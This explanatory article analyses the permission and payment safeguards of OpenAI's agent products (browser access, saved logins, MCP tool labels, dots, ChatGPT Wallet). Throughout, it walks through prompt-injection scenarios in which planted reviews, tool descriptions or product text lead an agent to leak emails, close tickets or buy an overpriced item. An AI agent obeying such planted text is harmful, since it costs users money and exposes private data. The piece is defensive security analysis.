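The agent now asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site once, allow it permanently or allow all sites. This is more precise than Atlas's logged-in mode, which opened every account at once. Suppose a user has allowed only a supermarket's site, and a planted product review directs the agent to the user's mailbox. The agent should then have to ask before using the mailbox, giving the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

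Much of that protection disappears if the user allows all sites. In the Codex version, OpenAI labels the equivalent setting "Elevated Risk". OpenAI is stricter about browsing history, which may contain search terms and the addresses of internal company pages. Users cannot give the agent permanent access to the history, so it has to ask each time.

The permission also covers a whole site, which can hold both harmless and sensitive material. A user who lets the agent into Gmail to find a flight confirmation also gives it access to the rest of the mailbox. The user may not see what it does there, because the extension works in the background without taking over the user's browsing, according to its Chrome Web Store listing.

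### Dots and saved passwords

The cloud browser gained access to logged-in accounts in a different way. OpenAI did not let it use a password manager at its launch in July 2026. When OpenAI added a sign-in form in August, it kept Operator's rule almost unchanged. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, one advantage over working in the user's own browser is that the cloud browser has no access to the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing cookies. It therefore starts without being signed in to any account, as Operator did.

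On 2 December 2026, OpenAI began letting dots, which use the same cloud browser, sign in to supported websites with a saved login, so the user no longer has to type it. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) lists three places the login can come from: OpenAI's own ChatGPT Password Manager, a connected account with the password manager 1Password, or the password manager on the user's phone. OpenAI had not published a list of the supported websites.

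With 1Password, the dot asks for the login when it reaches the login page. The user chooses the saved login in 1Password, checks the website's address and approves or refuses the request. OpenAI says the model is not shown the password, and 1Password says agents can log in without seeing it.

The approval step keeps part of the protection Operator's rule gave, since the user still has to agree before the agent enters an account and the password stays hidden from the model. But approving on a phone takes less time and attention than taking over a browser and typing. This is convenient when the user is doing something else, but it also makes it easier to approve a login without thinking. OpenAI has published no figures on how often users refuse a login or notice a wrong address.

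One approval can also cover a lot of later work, since the dot stays signed in until the session expires, as Xcelcor explains. Operator stayed logged in too, but it worked on tasks the user had just requested. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots take on "ongoing responsibilities" and find ways to help before the user asks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices a lower price for a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

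This is far from the well-scoped action that Stuckey recommended for logged-in mode in 2025. The user may approve a login before the dot's later tasks on that site exist, and so cannot judge how narrow they will be. OpenAI has other safeguards for those tasks. Dots are supposed to ask before a payment or a booking, and the user must take over to change a password or transfer money. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce but do not eliminate the risk from planted instructions.

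OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers on the same day as the new sign-in, so more people can now give dots this access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that dots were limited to Pro subscribers because of the computing power they need and to give OpenAI a chance to learn how people use them. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that OpenAI attributed the expansion to efficiency gains.

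Users can sign the dot out by clearing the cloud browser's cookies, for one site or for all of them. They can also disconnect 1Password in the settings, which stops the dot from requesting more logins from it, but existing sessions stay open until the user clears their cookies.

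## Writing to connected apps, from connectors to dots

Clearing the cloud browser's cookies signs a dot out of websites, but the dot can still use the user's connected apps. ChatGPT reaches those apps without a browser, under a separate authorisation the user gives when connecting an account. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots could connect to more than 4,000 apps at their launch in September 2026. Fourteen months earlier, ChatGPT agent's connectors could only read data from apps.

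### How far the first connectors were read-only

ChatGPT could change data in outside services well before 2025. From November 2023, people who built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, could give it "actions" that called another company's service to fetch, send or edit data. The developer could mark each action as consequential or not. ChatGPT always asked the user before a consequential action, and for the rest it offered an "always allow" button. If the developer didn't mark an action, ChatGPT treated it as consequential unless it only fetched data.

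The connectors that OpenAI introduced in 2025 were more limited. They let ChatGPT search a mailbox or file store and open what it found. Companies could build connectors to their own data, but OpenAI supported only two operations in them, search and document fetch. Even after OpenAI renamed connectors "apps", its help page for ChatGPT agent listed them as a tool "for accessing data sources".

Read-only access kept ChatGPT agent from deleting files through a connector, but the agent could still leak their contents. In July 2025, OpenAI warned that a prompt injection could lead it to do this, because it could send the data out through its browser.

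In September 2025, OpenAI lifted the read-only limit for users who switched on "developer mode". These users could connect ChatGPT to any server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and use all of its tools, including those that write data. MCP, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for linking AI models to outside services.

### One tool call, step by step

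In MCP, a tool is a single named operation. For example, a caretaker might connect ChatGPT to the system where tenants report repairs and ask it to close the ticket about the broken heating.

1. When the caretaker first connects the system, its server sends ChatGPT a list of tools. Each entry has a name, such as `close_ticket`, a description in ordinary language, a list of the arguments the tool needs, and labels for the kind of action it performs.
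2. ChatGPT's software puts the names, descriptions and argument lists into the model's input, along with the caretaker's request.
3. The model chooses `find_ticket` and writes "broken heating" as the search text. The tool has a read-only label, so the software sends the call without asking.
4. The server searches the caretaker's account and returns the ticket's number and text, which the software adds to the model's input.
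5. The model chooses `close_ticket` and fills in the number. This tool has no read-only label, so the software holds the call and shows the caretaker what the model wants to send.
6. If the caretaker approves, the server closes the ticket and returns a short result. The model reads it, then either calls another tool or reports that the job is done.

The approval in step 5 is more reliable than Operator's confirmations, which depended on the model recognising that an action was important. Here the software stops every call to a tool that lacks the read-only label, regardless of the model's judgment. But the software has to rely on the server for that label.

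### Trusting the developer's labels

The company that runs the repairs system writes its labels, and OpenAI checks them when the company submits an app for publication. Drio's developer guide, *10 Things OpenAI Doesn't Tell You About Submitting a ChatGPT App*, describes three labels that a developer must set for each tool. They mark whether the tool is read-only, whether it may destroy something, and whether it deals with the outside world rather than a closed system.

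Developers must also justify each label in writing. According to Drio, wrong labels are a leading cause of rejection, because ChatGPT uses the labels to decide whether to ask the user before a call.

If the company labelled `close_ticket` as read-only, ChatGPT could close tickets without asking. A company could mislabel a tool by accident. For example, a tool for viewing an invoice might also mark it as seen, and the developer might not think of that as a change. MCP's specification calls the labels "hints" and tells programs such as ChatGPT not to trust them unless they come from a trusted server.

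Even a tool correctly labeled read-only can leak private data, because the label covers only changes to data and the server receives whatever the model writes as arguments. A dishonest developer could add an argument called "context" to `find_ticket` and use the tool's description to ask for a summary of the user's recent emails. The description is part of the model's input, so the model might comply. If read-only tools are allowed to run freely, the user would see no prompt, since the tool changes nothing.

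OpenAI tries to prevent this through its rules for published plugins, which is what it now calls apps and the instructions that come with them. It requires "clear, accurate, and straightforward" names and descriptions and predictable behaviour, and it doesn't let plugins imply that OpenAI made or endorsed them. However, a tool's code runs on the developer's server, where the developer can change it after the review.

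Even a correctly labeled tool from an honest developer can return dangerous text, because the developer doesn't write all the data. In the example, a tenant wrote the ticket. If the ticket contains an instruction to close every other complaint about the building, the server will pass it on unchanged.

### Developer mode and remembered approvals

Users of developer mode could connect servers that OpenAI had not reviewed. OpenAI's documentation called the mode "powerful but dangerous" and said it was for developers who knew how to configure and test connectors safely. It warned of prompt injection, mistaken write actions that could destroy data, and malicious servers that could try to steal information.

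By default, ChatGPT asked the user for approval before every write action, and it treated any tool without a read-only label as one that writes. Before approving, the user could inspect the exact data the model would send.

Users could also tell ChatGPT to remember their approval or refusal of a particular tool. The choice lasted for the rest of the conversation or until the user refreshed the page. OpenAI advised users to use this option only with applications they trusted not to make unwanted changes.

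A remembered approval covers the whole tool, not just the action the user saw. If the caretaker approves closing the heating ticket and has ChatGPT remember the choice, the model can close any other ticket in the same conversation without asking again. If a tenant had planted an instruction to close other tickets, the model could now act on it without the caretaker being prompted. The approval lasts only for that conversation, but an agent can close a lot of tickets in that time.

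### Apps, shared agents and tasks that start themselves

In October 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT to apps from other companies, starting with a few such as Spotify, Canva and Expedia. Ordinary users could now use MCP tools without turning on developer mode. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, updated that December, use "Apps" to cover these products, connectors made in developer mode and the older actions in custom GPTs.

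Apps that go by the shared name differ greatly in what they can do, so users have to check each one to learn whether it can write. According to OpenAI's release notes, an iCloud connection added in October 2026 can find emails and update calendar events. The OneNote plugin can create and change notes, while nine apps for searching public healthcare data can only read.

In August 2026, OpenAI also let users connect several accounts each for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, and in September it extended this to other plugins. ChatGPT can therefore work with personal and work mailboxes in one conversation. This is useful for planning a week, but an email planted in one mailbox can influence what ChatGPT does in the other.

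In April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which a team can build once and share in ChatGPT or Slack. Techyes' *Openai chatgpt workspace agents custom teams bots* quotes OpenAI as saying that these agents "ask for approval when needed". But the colleague who runs a shared agent may not have decided when approval is needed.

The Context (2026) argued that any user of such an agent should be able to find out, without searching through a chat transcript, what triggered a run, which tools the agent called, what it changed and where it asked for approval.

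Since 29 September 2026, an event in a connected app has been able to start a task that the user set up earlier. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the trigger can be a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code).

Starting tasks when emails arrive gives an attacker more control over when the agent runs. With an ordinary mailbox assistant, a planted email does nothing until the user asks the assistant to read the mail. If every new message starts a task, the attacker can use a single email to start the agent and give it text to read. Users can restrict a Gmail task to a certain sender or subject. The sender filter is the better protection, since an attacker can write any subject line.

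OpenAI says such a task may pause when an action needs approval. The pause protects the user, but a task that starts at three in the morning may then wait for hours.

### What a dot may do unasked

OpenAI had been moving towards agents that act before the user asks since September 2025, when it released Pulse, a feature that prepared personal updates for users. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, noted that Pulse connected to email and calendars. She expected each further data stream to "create even more actions that your AI assistant can take".

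According to OpenAI, a dot uses only read-only tools when it does background research that nobody requested. In one demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and, without being asked, suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order and waits for approval before placing it.

Still, planted instructions can be harder for a dot to spot when it does research nobody requested. An instruction to forward an email looks out of place when the user has asked for flour and eggs, but a dot looking for any way to be useful has no request to compare it with, so forwarding the email could seem helpful. Read-only tools keep the dot from sending the email at that stage, but the planted text may affect what it suggests later.

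For other work, users choose what the dot can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. They can pause it at any time and write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. They still can't delegate password changes or the approval of purchases.

GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered dots at launch, also came with extra automated monitoring for cases where an agent may have misread the user's instructions. If it finds a possible case, it may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can decide what to do.

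### A standing rule and a single confirmation

A confirmation shows the user the exact action to approve, such as sending a particular message to a particular person. A standing rule covers future actions, so the user has to imagine them, and someone or something else has to decide later whether each one fits the rule.

One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. Suppose the organiser gives the dot standing permission to swap shifts when a volunteer asks. If the dot had to confirm each swap with the organiser first, the organiser might notice a name that isn't on the list. Under the standing permission, the dot has to judge whether an email really comes from a volunteer. If it gets this wrong, it may make a change that the organiser never meant to allow, while appearing to follow the rule.

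The precision of the user's rule also matters. Software can enforce a ban on one named tool by refusing every call to it, but a permission for "small changes" needs interpretation, probably by a model, and an attacker can try to influence that interpretation with planted text.

Standing rules have some advantages, though. A user can write one calmly instead of deciding in the middle of other work, and a rule that blocks an action still applies when the user is too busy to read a confirmation. So a careful user might combine the two, blocking all deletion and keeping a confirmation for every message to someone new.

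### Pressure to ask less often

Users had complained about obstacles since the first agents. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on ChatGPT agent, acknowledged that an agent could have too much access but considered too little access the main problem for the time being. One complaint was that the agent did not keep its access between sessions, so users had to grant it again.

More than a year later, OpenAI cited users' behaviour when it loosened the default permissions for Health, ChatGPT's feature for medical and fitness information. Until 14 September 2026, new Health connections started with their own permission setting. They now follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. Under that setting, ChatGPT can use the health data whenever it is relevant without asking each time.

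OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip those requests. This is good evidence that most of them found the requests unnecessary, but it doesn't show that skipping them was safe, or that users had thought about what else ChatGPT could read in the same conversation. The figure is also about using data within ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the approval requirement for sensitive actions, and its example is emailing a running partner a training plan based on the user's data.

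The 70% that OpenAI observed had decided to skip the requests, but under the change, a new user who never opens the settings skips them without deciding to.

Users are likely to feel more pressure to let dots act without approval. Someone watching ChatGPT work can approve an action in seconds, but OpenAI promotes dots as agents that keep working while the user does something else. Each request for approval then interrupts either the user or the work, and a task that stalls in the morning may still be waiting when the user returns in the evening.

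OpenAI has given users some ways to follow a dot's work without approving every step. At launch, dots had an "Activity View" in which users could watch the work and redirect it. oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI added an overview of what a dot is monitoring and working on, where users can check results and delete tasks. These screens help users find mistakes, but often only after the dot has made them.

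### From Pro subscribers to Plus worldwide

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced dots on 29 September 2026. OpenAI first offered it to adults on the Pro plan and companies on the Business Premium plan. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait, but Business Premium users there did not. Enterprise customers could try a beta version if an administrator switched it on.

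*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested dots with selected Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide, including in the European countries it had previously left out, and to companies on the cheaper Business Standard plan. The whole expansion took nine weeks. Unlike the first Pro subscribers, most of the new users could let their dots sign in with saved logins from the start.

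OpenAI is also adding ways for people to reach a dot. In October, it began letting users text their dots, but a dot can exchange texts only with its user. Next, OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy a dot into a conversation with other people. Those people's messages will then reach the dot too.

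## Purchases: from typing in the card yourself to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's agents have been able to order goods since January 2025, but OpenAI has changed how the shop gets the card details and what has to happen before an order goes through. With Operator and ChatGPT agent, the user took over the browser at checkout and typed in the card number. With Instant Checkout, the user pressed a "Buy" button in the chat. With ChatGPT Wallet, a dot pays from a stored card after the user approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan.

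To test all of these designs, suppose a user asks for an electric kettle costing no more than $40. Someone has planted a line on a shop's page telling shopping assistants that cheap kettles have a safety defect and that they should order a certain $95 model instead. The attack succeeds if the agent buys the $95 kettle, even if the attacker never gets the user's card number.

### Takeover at checkout

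With Operator, the purchase would go as follows. ChatGPT agent kept the same basic arrangement.

1. The agent searches the shops, chooses a kettle and puts it in the cart without consulting the user.
2. It opens the checkout page and hands the browser to the user.
3. The user types the card number into the shop's form. The model doesn't see the number, but the shop receives the real card details.
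4. The user returns control. The agent describes the order and asks for approval.
5. If the user agrees, the agent presses the button that places the order.

If the planted line deceives the agent, it reaches the checkout with the $95 kettle. The user's best chance to notice is while typing the card number, because the shop's page is on the screen then and usually shows the item and the total. OpenAI designed takeover to keep card numbers from the model, so this chance to check the order was a side effect.

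The confirmation in step 4 is weaker because the agent writes the description. A deceived agent might present the $95 kettle as what the user wanted, just as Operator once described an attacker's survey as something the user had requested. The agent might also place the order without asking, because only its training makes it ask.

Once the user has typed in the card number, nothing outside the model stops the order from going through. The agent could change the quantity from one to two, and the shop would charge for both. A dishonest shop that receives the real card number can also charge it again or sell it. Takeover doesn't protect against this, even if the agent chose the shop.

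### Instant Checkout and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 for US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, a far larger group than Operator's first users. Instant Checkout users could buy only one item at a time, and only from US sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI said more than a million merchants on the shop platform Shopify would follow.

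For these purchases, ChatGPT exchanged messages with the merchant's computers using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. The protocol has separate parts for finding products, agreeing on the order and paying.

Merchants describe their goods in a product feed, a structured file with details such as price, stock and delivery. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, the protocol's documentation, asks for a new copy every day and bars merchants from listing alcohol, weapons, prescription medicines and some other goods. OpenAI could keep such goods out of the feed, whereas Operator had to recognise them and refuse to buy them.

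Each purchase has a checkout session, a record kept on the merchant's server. ChatGPT's software opens the session with the chosen item, and the merchant returns the price, tax and delivery options. Whenever the user changes the order, the merchant returns the whole cart with a new total. In an example from OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a $3 item with 30 cents of tax and $1 for standard delivery comes to $4.30. Switching to express delivery for $5 raises the total to $8.30. The merchant's server does this arithmetic, so the total doesn't depend on the model reading a page correctly.

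To make a payment, OpenAI's software sends the card details to a payment provider along with an "allowance" that limits their use. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page, the allowance covers one payment and specifies the merchant, the checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry date. The provider returns a payment token, which substitutes for the card details and works only within those limits. Stripe supplied the first version and tied each token to one merchant and the total of one cart.

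For the user, buying the kettle would go like this:

1. The user asks for a kettle, and ChatGPT shows several with their prices.
2. The user chooses one and taps "Buy".
3. ChatGPT's software opens a checkout session, and the merchant returns the total.
4. The user confirms the order, delivery and payment details. ChatGPT subscribers can use the card with which they already pay OpenAI.
5. The payment provider issues the token, and ChatGPT's software passes it to the merchant. Most merchants never handle the card number, although some large ones can set up a connection in which they do.
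6. The merchant accepts or declines the order and charges the card.

The merchant is the seller of record, so its name appears on the customer's card statement and it handles refunds and disputes. A browser agent could easily press the order button again after a page fails to load. To avoid duplicate orders, the protocol has each request carry a key and requires the merchant to return the first result if the same request arrives twice.

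With Instant Checkout, the user picked the product, pressed "Buy" and confirmed the details. ChatGPT could then pass on the order, which was less than Operator had been able to do eight months earlier. OpenAI presented the launch as a first step towards "agentic commerce", but The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called that wording premature because a person still found the product and clicked the button.

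The planted line could therefore affect only the recommendation. ChatGPT might put the $95 kettle first, or repeat the false warning about cheap ones. The user would still see the price before tapping "Buy", and the total would come from the merchant. The token would stop the merchant from charging more than the user had confirmed, and no other shop could use it.

But a user who believed the warning would press "Buy" and pay $95. Merchants also write their own product feeds, so a dishonest merchant could try to plant text there. OpenAI asks merchants for "concise, factual copy".

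### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI shelved Instant Checkout in early 2026 and now advises most developers to send buyers to the merchant's own checkout page. In June, Visa (2026) announced a partnership to bring its payment network to OpenAI's products. Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, gave the example of a person who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, after which ChatGPT finds and buys a pair by itself (Quartz, 2026).

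Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, gave the agent less freedom than that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) sets out the process. Applied to the kettle, it would go like this:

1. The user adds a card to Wallet once.
2. The user asks a dot for a kettle. The dot chooses one and prepares the order.
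3. The user reviews the items, the total and the selected card.
4. The user approves the order with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. This leaves a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy.
5. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The dot pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card details.

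Because of the order of steps 4 and 5, the dot has no token to spend or leak until the user approves. If it always held a working card number, a single successful prompt injection could be enough for an attacker to use it.

Merchants had to adopt the Agentic Commerce Protocol to receive Instant Checkout's token, but Wallet's token looks like an ordinary card number. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that it works with existing checkout pages, although a shop's fraud filter may still refuse the purchase. A dot can therefore try to buy from many more shops, including those that have never made an arrangement with OpenAI.

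At launch, Wallet was open to Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or over with an eligible US-issued card. It worked only through dots, though OpenAI describes it as a product for agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex as well. OpenAI said it was starting small to learn from real use, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026).

Three weeks later, on 4 December, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reported an extension of the wallet to US Plus subscribers who have access to dots. The extension covers consumer and small business cards that American Express itself issues. Apetrei doesn't mention Visa or Mastercard holders on the Plus plan.

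Three weeks is probably long enough to find out whether payments go through, but it's a short time to learn about disputes, since some customers won't notice a wrong purchase until the card statement arrives.

In the kettle example, a deceived dot would present the $95 model for approval. The user, who set a $40 limit, would probably notice. A user who had asked only for "a good kettle" would have less to judge it by, and the dot might cite the false safety warning as its reason for choosing the more expensive model. The fingerprint would confirm who approved the purchase, but not whether that reason was true.

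### What still holds if the model is deceived

The table compares how each design would limit a deceived agent.

| | Takeover | Instant Checkout | Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the total the user sees | The shop's page during takeover, then the agent's description | The merchant's server | A review screen; launch reports don't say what supplies its figures |
| What makes the agent wait for approval | Its training | The "Buy" button and order confirmation | A security check before the network issues a token |
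| Limit on the charge | Whatever the card allows | One merchant, one payment, a maximum amount | Launch reports mention an expiry date but no limit on merchant or amount |
| Does the shop get the real card number? | Yes | Usually not | No |

Wallet's review step depends on the screen showing the correct items and price. With Instant Checkout, the merchant's server supplied the items and the total. Wallet works at shops that may have no such connection to OpenAI, so software may have to read the order from the checkout page. If the agent does this and has been deceived, it could get the item or the price wrong. It would be safer for separate software to read the page, or for the shop to send the details directly.

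The token's limits matter after the user approves a purchase. Suppose the user approves a $40 kettle, and the agent reads the planted line only when it returns to the shop to pay. The agent could then buy the $95 model if the token works for any amount, but not if the network has tied the token to $40. OpenAI could prevent such a purchase by having the network refuse any charge that differs from the approved total.

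Even so, Wallet puts a stronger barrier before payment than Operator did, though the agent now does more of the work of buying. Operator needed the user to type in the card number, but it could then place the order with a click, and its training to ask first was the only safeguard. With Wallet, a dot can propose a payment, but it can't obtain the token until the user passes the security check, whatever a web page has led it to do.

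That barrier protects only payments that go through Wallet. Many shops let customers save a card in their account, and since December 2026 dots have been able to sign in to supported websites with a saved login. If a dot is signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file, it may not need Wallet's token to order. OpenAI still requires the user to approve a dot's purchases, but Wallet's fingerprint check would not enforce that rule for such an order.

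A purchase can also be wrong even when the total is correct. Newsroom America describes a review of the items, total and card, but doesn't mention the delivery address. If the review screen leaves it out, a planted instruction could have the user's order sent to someone else without changing the items or the total. Similarly, the screen might show a subscription trial that costs $1 today and $60 a month from January as a $1 purchase.

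Card companies add their own checks. Apetrei reports that American Express runs validation and risk checks to help ensure transactions are properly authorised. These might catch a thief using the Wallet, but they are unlikely to flag the kettle purchase, because the real cardholder approved an ordinary purchase from an ordinary shop.

### Spending without approval of each purchase

OpenAI doesn't intend to keep the check on every purchase forever. Steele reports that the company expects to let people hand their shopping over to an agent completely, within bounds they choose for the amount, the kind of goods or the period. Users would approve these purchases in advance, with "enhanced safeguards" that include biometric checks and clear records of authorisation. OpenAI has not given a date.

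In the kettle example, the user might allow a dot to spend up to $100 a month on household goods. The $95 kettle is within the limit and in the right category, so the planted line would succeed without the user seeing the order. The limit would keep the loss to $100 that month, but it doesn't help identify a wrong purchase, and an attacker can guess that a price under $100 is more likely to go through.

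A limit on each purchase doesn't cap total spending. If the user allows $100 per purchase and sets no monthly limit, the agent could buy 30 kettles at $95 each, spending $2,850, without breaking the rule. A monthly limit prevents this, as long as software outside the model keeps count.

Software can check an amount or a date exactly, but a category is harder to check. A department store sells kettles and also gift cards, which a thief can use almost like cash. If the agent decides which of these count as household goods, planted text may influence its decision.

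WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* reports that Visa planned similar guardrails in June: spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants. A list of approved merchants would stop an agent from paying an unfamiliar shop that an attacker had set up, but it wouldn't help if the attacker sold the $95 kettle through a marketplace on the list.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that requiring approval for each purchase won't last and shouldn't. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, calls an agent that needs such approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent".

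Wagman undervalues what the agent does before payment. Comparing twenty kettles takes much longer than reading one total and touching a fingerprint sensor, so a user who approves each purchase still saves most of the time. The argument is stronger for purchases that can't wait, such as concert tickets that go on sale while the user is asleep.

To make delegation work, Wagman wants agents to have a budget, a record of the user's priorities, and rules for when they must stop and ask, for example before buying anything nonrefundable. Merchants and payment companies would be able to verify the relevant rules without seeing all of the user's private instructions.

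Google's Agent Payments Protocol already uses cryptographic signatures to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman calls this necessary but insufficient, because a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user. It also can't prove that the agent wasn't deceived. A genuine record could show a limit of $100 for household goods even though the agent's reason for buying the $95 kettle came from an attacker.

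### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes with a business, such as one over a defective item. It's less clear what happens if the agent orders the wrong item and the shop delivers it as ordered.

Wagman gives the example of a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. The family authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent had ordered. Wagman points out that no rule currently determines whether the family, the maker of the model, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment provider should bear the loss.

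WCCB Charlotte reports that banks are concerned about fraud claims when an agent uses a customer's card. The agent might overspend or buy the wrong item, or the customer might say they never authorised the payment.

Wallet's record of consent helps most with that last problem. If a customer denies approving the kettle, there is a record of the purchase and of a security check on it. The same record could hurt a customer who approved the $95 kettle only because the dot had passed on a false warning. With full delegation, the record might show only that the customer agreed to certain limits, and the parties could argue over whether the kettle fell within them.

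Merchants may have to deal with a disputed purchase first. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, they handle refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment after a customer disputes it. Wallet also leaves returns and customer service to them. A shop that sent exactly what the agent ordered could lose time and money over a mistake by OpenAI's model. This gives shops a reason to be wary of orders from agents, and some companies already block them.

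OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies such as Riskified and Signifyd, and has published guidance to help merchants recognise genuine agent purchases. These measures should lead shops to decline fewer good orders by mistake, but they don't determine who pays when a shop rightly accepts an order the customer didn't want.

OpenAI's income could complicate such disputes. It charged merchants a small fee for each Instant Checkout purchase, and said that the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when OpenAI ranked merchants selling the same product, one factor was whether they had Instant Checkout. Constantin reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now.

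If OpenAI later earns money from sellers, an agent might favour a more expensive kettle even without an attacker, and the user would struggle to notice. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty like those for brokers and financial advisers, with disclosure of paid influence and independent checks on whether the agent followed the user's instructions.

For losses, Wagman suggests asking in advance who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made the party that hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops and banks a reason to upgrade.

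This test gives different answers about the kettle for the current Wallet and for the version OpenAI plans. Today the user sees the order before paying and could easily prevent the loss by reading the price. Under full delegation, the user might not see the order until the kettle arrives. OpenAI, which trains and monitors the agent, would then be in a better position to prevent the mistake, so it would have a weaker case for leaving the loss with the user.

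## Theory: why private data, untrusted text and a way out are dangerous together

OpenAI trains its agents to ignore planted text such as the false warning about cheap kettles. Training makes such attacks less likely to work but doesn't rule them out. Web developers once had a similar problem with databases and found a fix that rules out those attacks.

Suppose a shop's website builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type in the search box. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a product name can make the database reveal or change its records. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before filling the blank, so it treats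 the text only as something to search for.

### One stream of text

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the comparison can lead developers to expect a similar fix, when there may never be one. A language model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

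Developers label the parts of the input, for example as a user's message or the contents of a web page. But the labels are in the same sequence as the text, and only training makes the model treat the labelled parts differently.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of these labels. They put different labels on identical passages and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then tried the classifier on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with text written in the style of the model's own reasoning but labelled as a user's message. The classifier still gave an 85% probability that the text was reasoning, the same as when the label was correct. So a model may process a line on a web page as a user's request if it sounds like one.

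*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data the same way and do not enforce a separation between them. The proof leaves open whether a differently built model could do better.

False claims on a web page could still mislead a model that never followed instructions from web pages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can corrupt the details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, without containing any instructions. The claim that cheap kettles have a safety defect works this way. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they stop a visitor's text from acting as a command but don't check whether it is true.

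### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data

In a theft, the attacker uses planted text to tell the agent what to take and where to send it. This kind of theft can't happen if the private data, the untrusted text or the way out is missing. The data can leave in an email or in a web address, even if the agent only loads an image from that address or shows it to the user as a link.

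The table applies the trifecta to four of OpenAI's arrangements. The last column lists harm that an attacker could cause without stealing data.

| | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Harm without theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent with a mailbox connector | The mailbox | Emails and web pages | The browser | Changes on any site where the user has logged in |
| Atlas, logged in | Every account open in the browser | Web pages, emails and posts | Web addresses and the user's own accounts | Messages, orders and deletions in the user's name |
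| Atlas, logged out | Only what the user puts in the request | Web pages | Web addresses | A distorted recommendation |
| A dot with Wallet | Not the card number, but possibly memory and connected apps | Shops' pages and any connected mailbox | Web addresses and forms on shops' sites | A wrong purchase |

ChatGPT agent and logged-in Atlas had all three elements. A mailbox alone supplies two of them, because it holds private messages and accepts mail from anyone. If the agent can also send email, the mailbox supplies the third.

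Logged-out Atlas mostly lacked private data. Whether a dot with Wallet has the whole trifecta depends mainly on what else the user has connected.

### Harm without theft

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses some other attacks. The order for the $95 kettle needs no private data and sends none to the attacker. An agent that deletes a folder because of a planted instruction also does damage, even if nothing leaves the user's account.

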